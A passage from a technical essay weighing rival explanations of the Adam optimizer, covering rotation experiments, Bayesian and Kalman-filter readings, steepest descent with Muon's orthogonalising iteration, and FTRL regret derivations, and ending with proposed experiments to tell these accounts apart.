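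Any explanation that gives the same answer in every coordinate system must therefore be incomplete. For example, neither the overall size of the gradient noise nor the heaviness of its tails can be a full explanation. The researchers also tested quantities that do change under rotation. The bound on the largest gradient coordinate, which appears in early convergence proofs, improved under the global rotation even though that rotation slowed training. The sum of the absolute values of the Hessian's entries changed in the right direction for the global and singular-vector rotations, but not for rotations within output neurons. The quantity that tracked performance best was how close to equal the singular values of each layer's update were. Muon makes them equal by design, but it is still unclear why this should help.

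In the rotated runs, each of Adam's averages still solved its own KL-regularised problem exactly in the new coordinates, so the inference was as valid as before, but one model trained far more slowly. These runs are among the clearest evidence that claim 1 and claim 4 are separate.

The Bayesian account can accommodate the result, but only through its approximation. With a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, rotating the gradient by $Q$ turns $m$ into $Qm$ and $\Sigma$ into $Q\Sigma Q^\top$, and the whitened step rotates with them:

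$$(Q\Sigma Q^\top)^{-1/2}\,Qm = Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2}m$$

So the unrestricted model has no preferred coordinates. Adam acquires some when it keeps only the diagonal of $\Sigma$ to save memory. A Bayesian could reply that the usual coordinates are good because gradient noise is less correlated in them, so Adam discards less information. We can measure the discarded information as the KL divergence from the full Gaussian to its diagonal approximation, $\tfrac12\big(\sum_i\log\Sigma_{ii} - \log|\Sigma|\big)$. If the reply is right, rotations that increase this divergence should slow training, and the singular-vector rotation should reduce the divergence. We can calculate it for small groups of weights, and a negative result would count against the noise-based account specifically.

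### How much a recovered formula proves

Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Every exponential-family model gives a running average under the KL-regularised objective, so we can't use the running average in Adam to determine which model is right, or whether any is. The squared gradients narrow the choice to models whose statistics include squares, but FTRL also produces them, through an argument that doesn't involve probability.

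| Derivation | Averages produced | Step produced | Assumption that does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model of the gradient | Both, if $\beta_2=\beta_1$ | None | Gaussian family |
| Aitchison's filter over weights | Squared gradients only | Root in the long run | Drift is constant |
| Steepest descent | None | Sign of the gradient | Maximum norm |
| Discounted FTRL | Both, with guarantees if $\beta_2=\beta_1^2$ | Adam's | Step size that balances the regret bound |

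In each row, a different assumption would have produced a different optimiser. Adam's formula was already known, so the assumptions could be chosen to lead to it, which makes agreement with the formula a weak test of a derivation. The derivations could still be right, and more than one could be, since a sensible step may satisfy several criteria at once.

Defenders of the Bayesian reading can reply that a good derivation should fix previously free settings and suggest new methods, as well as recover a formula. This is the right standard, and the Bayesian reading partly meets it. It sets $\beta_2 = \beta_1$, which works well. In tests at several batch sizes, Orvieto and Gower found that equal rates raised perplexity by at most 0.3 points relative to the best $\beta_2$, much less than switching to Signum did. However, they observed this pattern first and built the theory on it, so the theory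 didn't predict it. The new methods AdaBayes, MND and MND-Muon are all competitive, but none clearly beats the best alternatives developed without a probability model.

Steepest descent has the stronger practical record. An appendix to Bernstein and Newhouse's paper gives a fast way to compute the polar factor using only matrix multiplications. Starting from a suitably scaled gradient matrix $X$, it repeats

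$$X \leftarrow \tfrac32 X - \tfrac12 XX^\top X$$

which pushes every nonzero singular value towards one. A value of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, 0.87 and then 0.98. Both researchers went on to co-author Muon, which combines this kind of iteration with momentum and which Parshakova and colleagues count among the most competitive current methods. Muon's success supports choosing a norm to suit the layer. It is less helpful as an explanation of Adam, because it suggests that the maximum norm is the wrong choice for most weight matrices, and the theory still doesn't explain the momentum.

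The online-learning derivation has mainly led to theorems. The follow-up paper *Adam with model exponential moving average is effective for nonconvex optimization* (2024) uses it to analyse a version of Adam that also averages the weights. According to Ahn and colleagues, this version achieves the optimal rate for finding stationary points of nonsmooth, nonconvex losses. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (2026), which gives a more modular analysis of dynamic regret, and *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) continue this work.

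A fairer comparison would use a hyperparameter for which the theories make different predictions, and the length of Adam's memory is a good candidate. One of Ahn and colleagues' regret bounds assumes well-behaved gradients and makes the best value of $1-\beta$ inversely proportional to the number of training steps, if the total movement of the best update stays the same. This matches other researchers' rule, proposed on different grounds, of keeping the number of memory refreshes constant. A Kalman filter instead sets $\beta$ from the ratio of drift to noise. If $\beta = 0.9$ is right for some batch size, quadrupling the batch cuts the noise variance to a quarter, and the best $\beta$ falls to about 0.81 if the drift stays the same. The regret bound does not directly imply any such change.

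Evidence that smaller batches need longer memories doesn't settle the matter, because runs with smaller batches usually also take more steps. Changing the batch size while holding the number of steps fixed would separate the effect of batch size from the effect of run length. Predicting each layer's best decay rate from its measured drift and noise, before any tuning, would be an even stricter test of the Bayesian reading.
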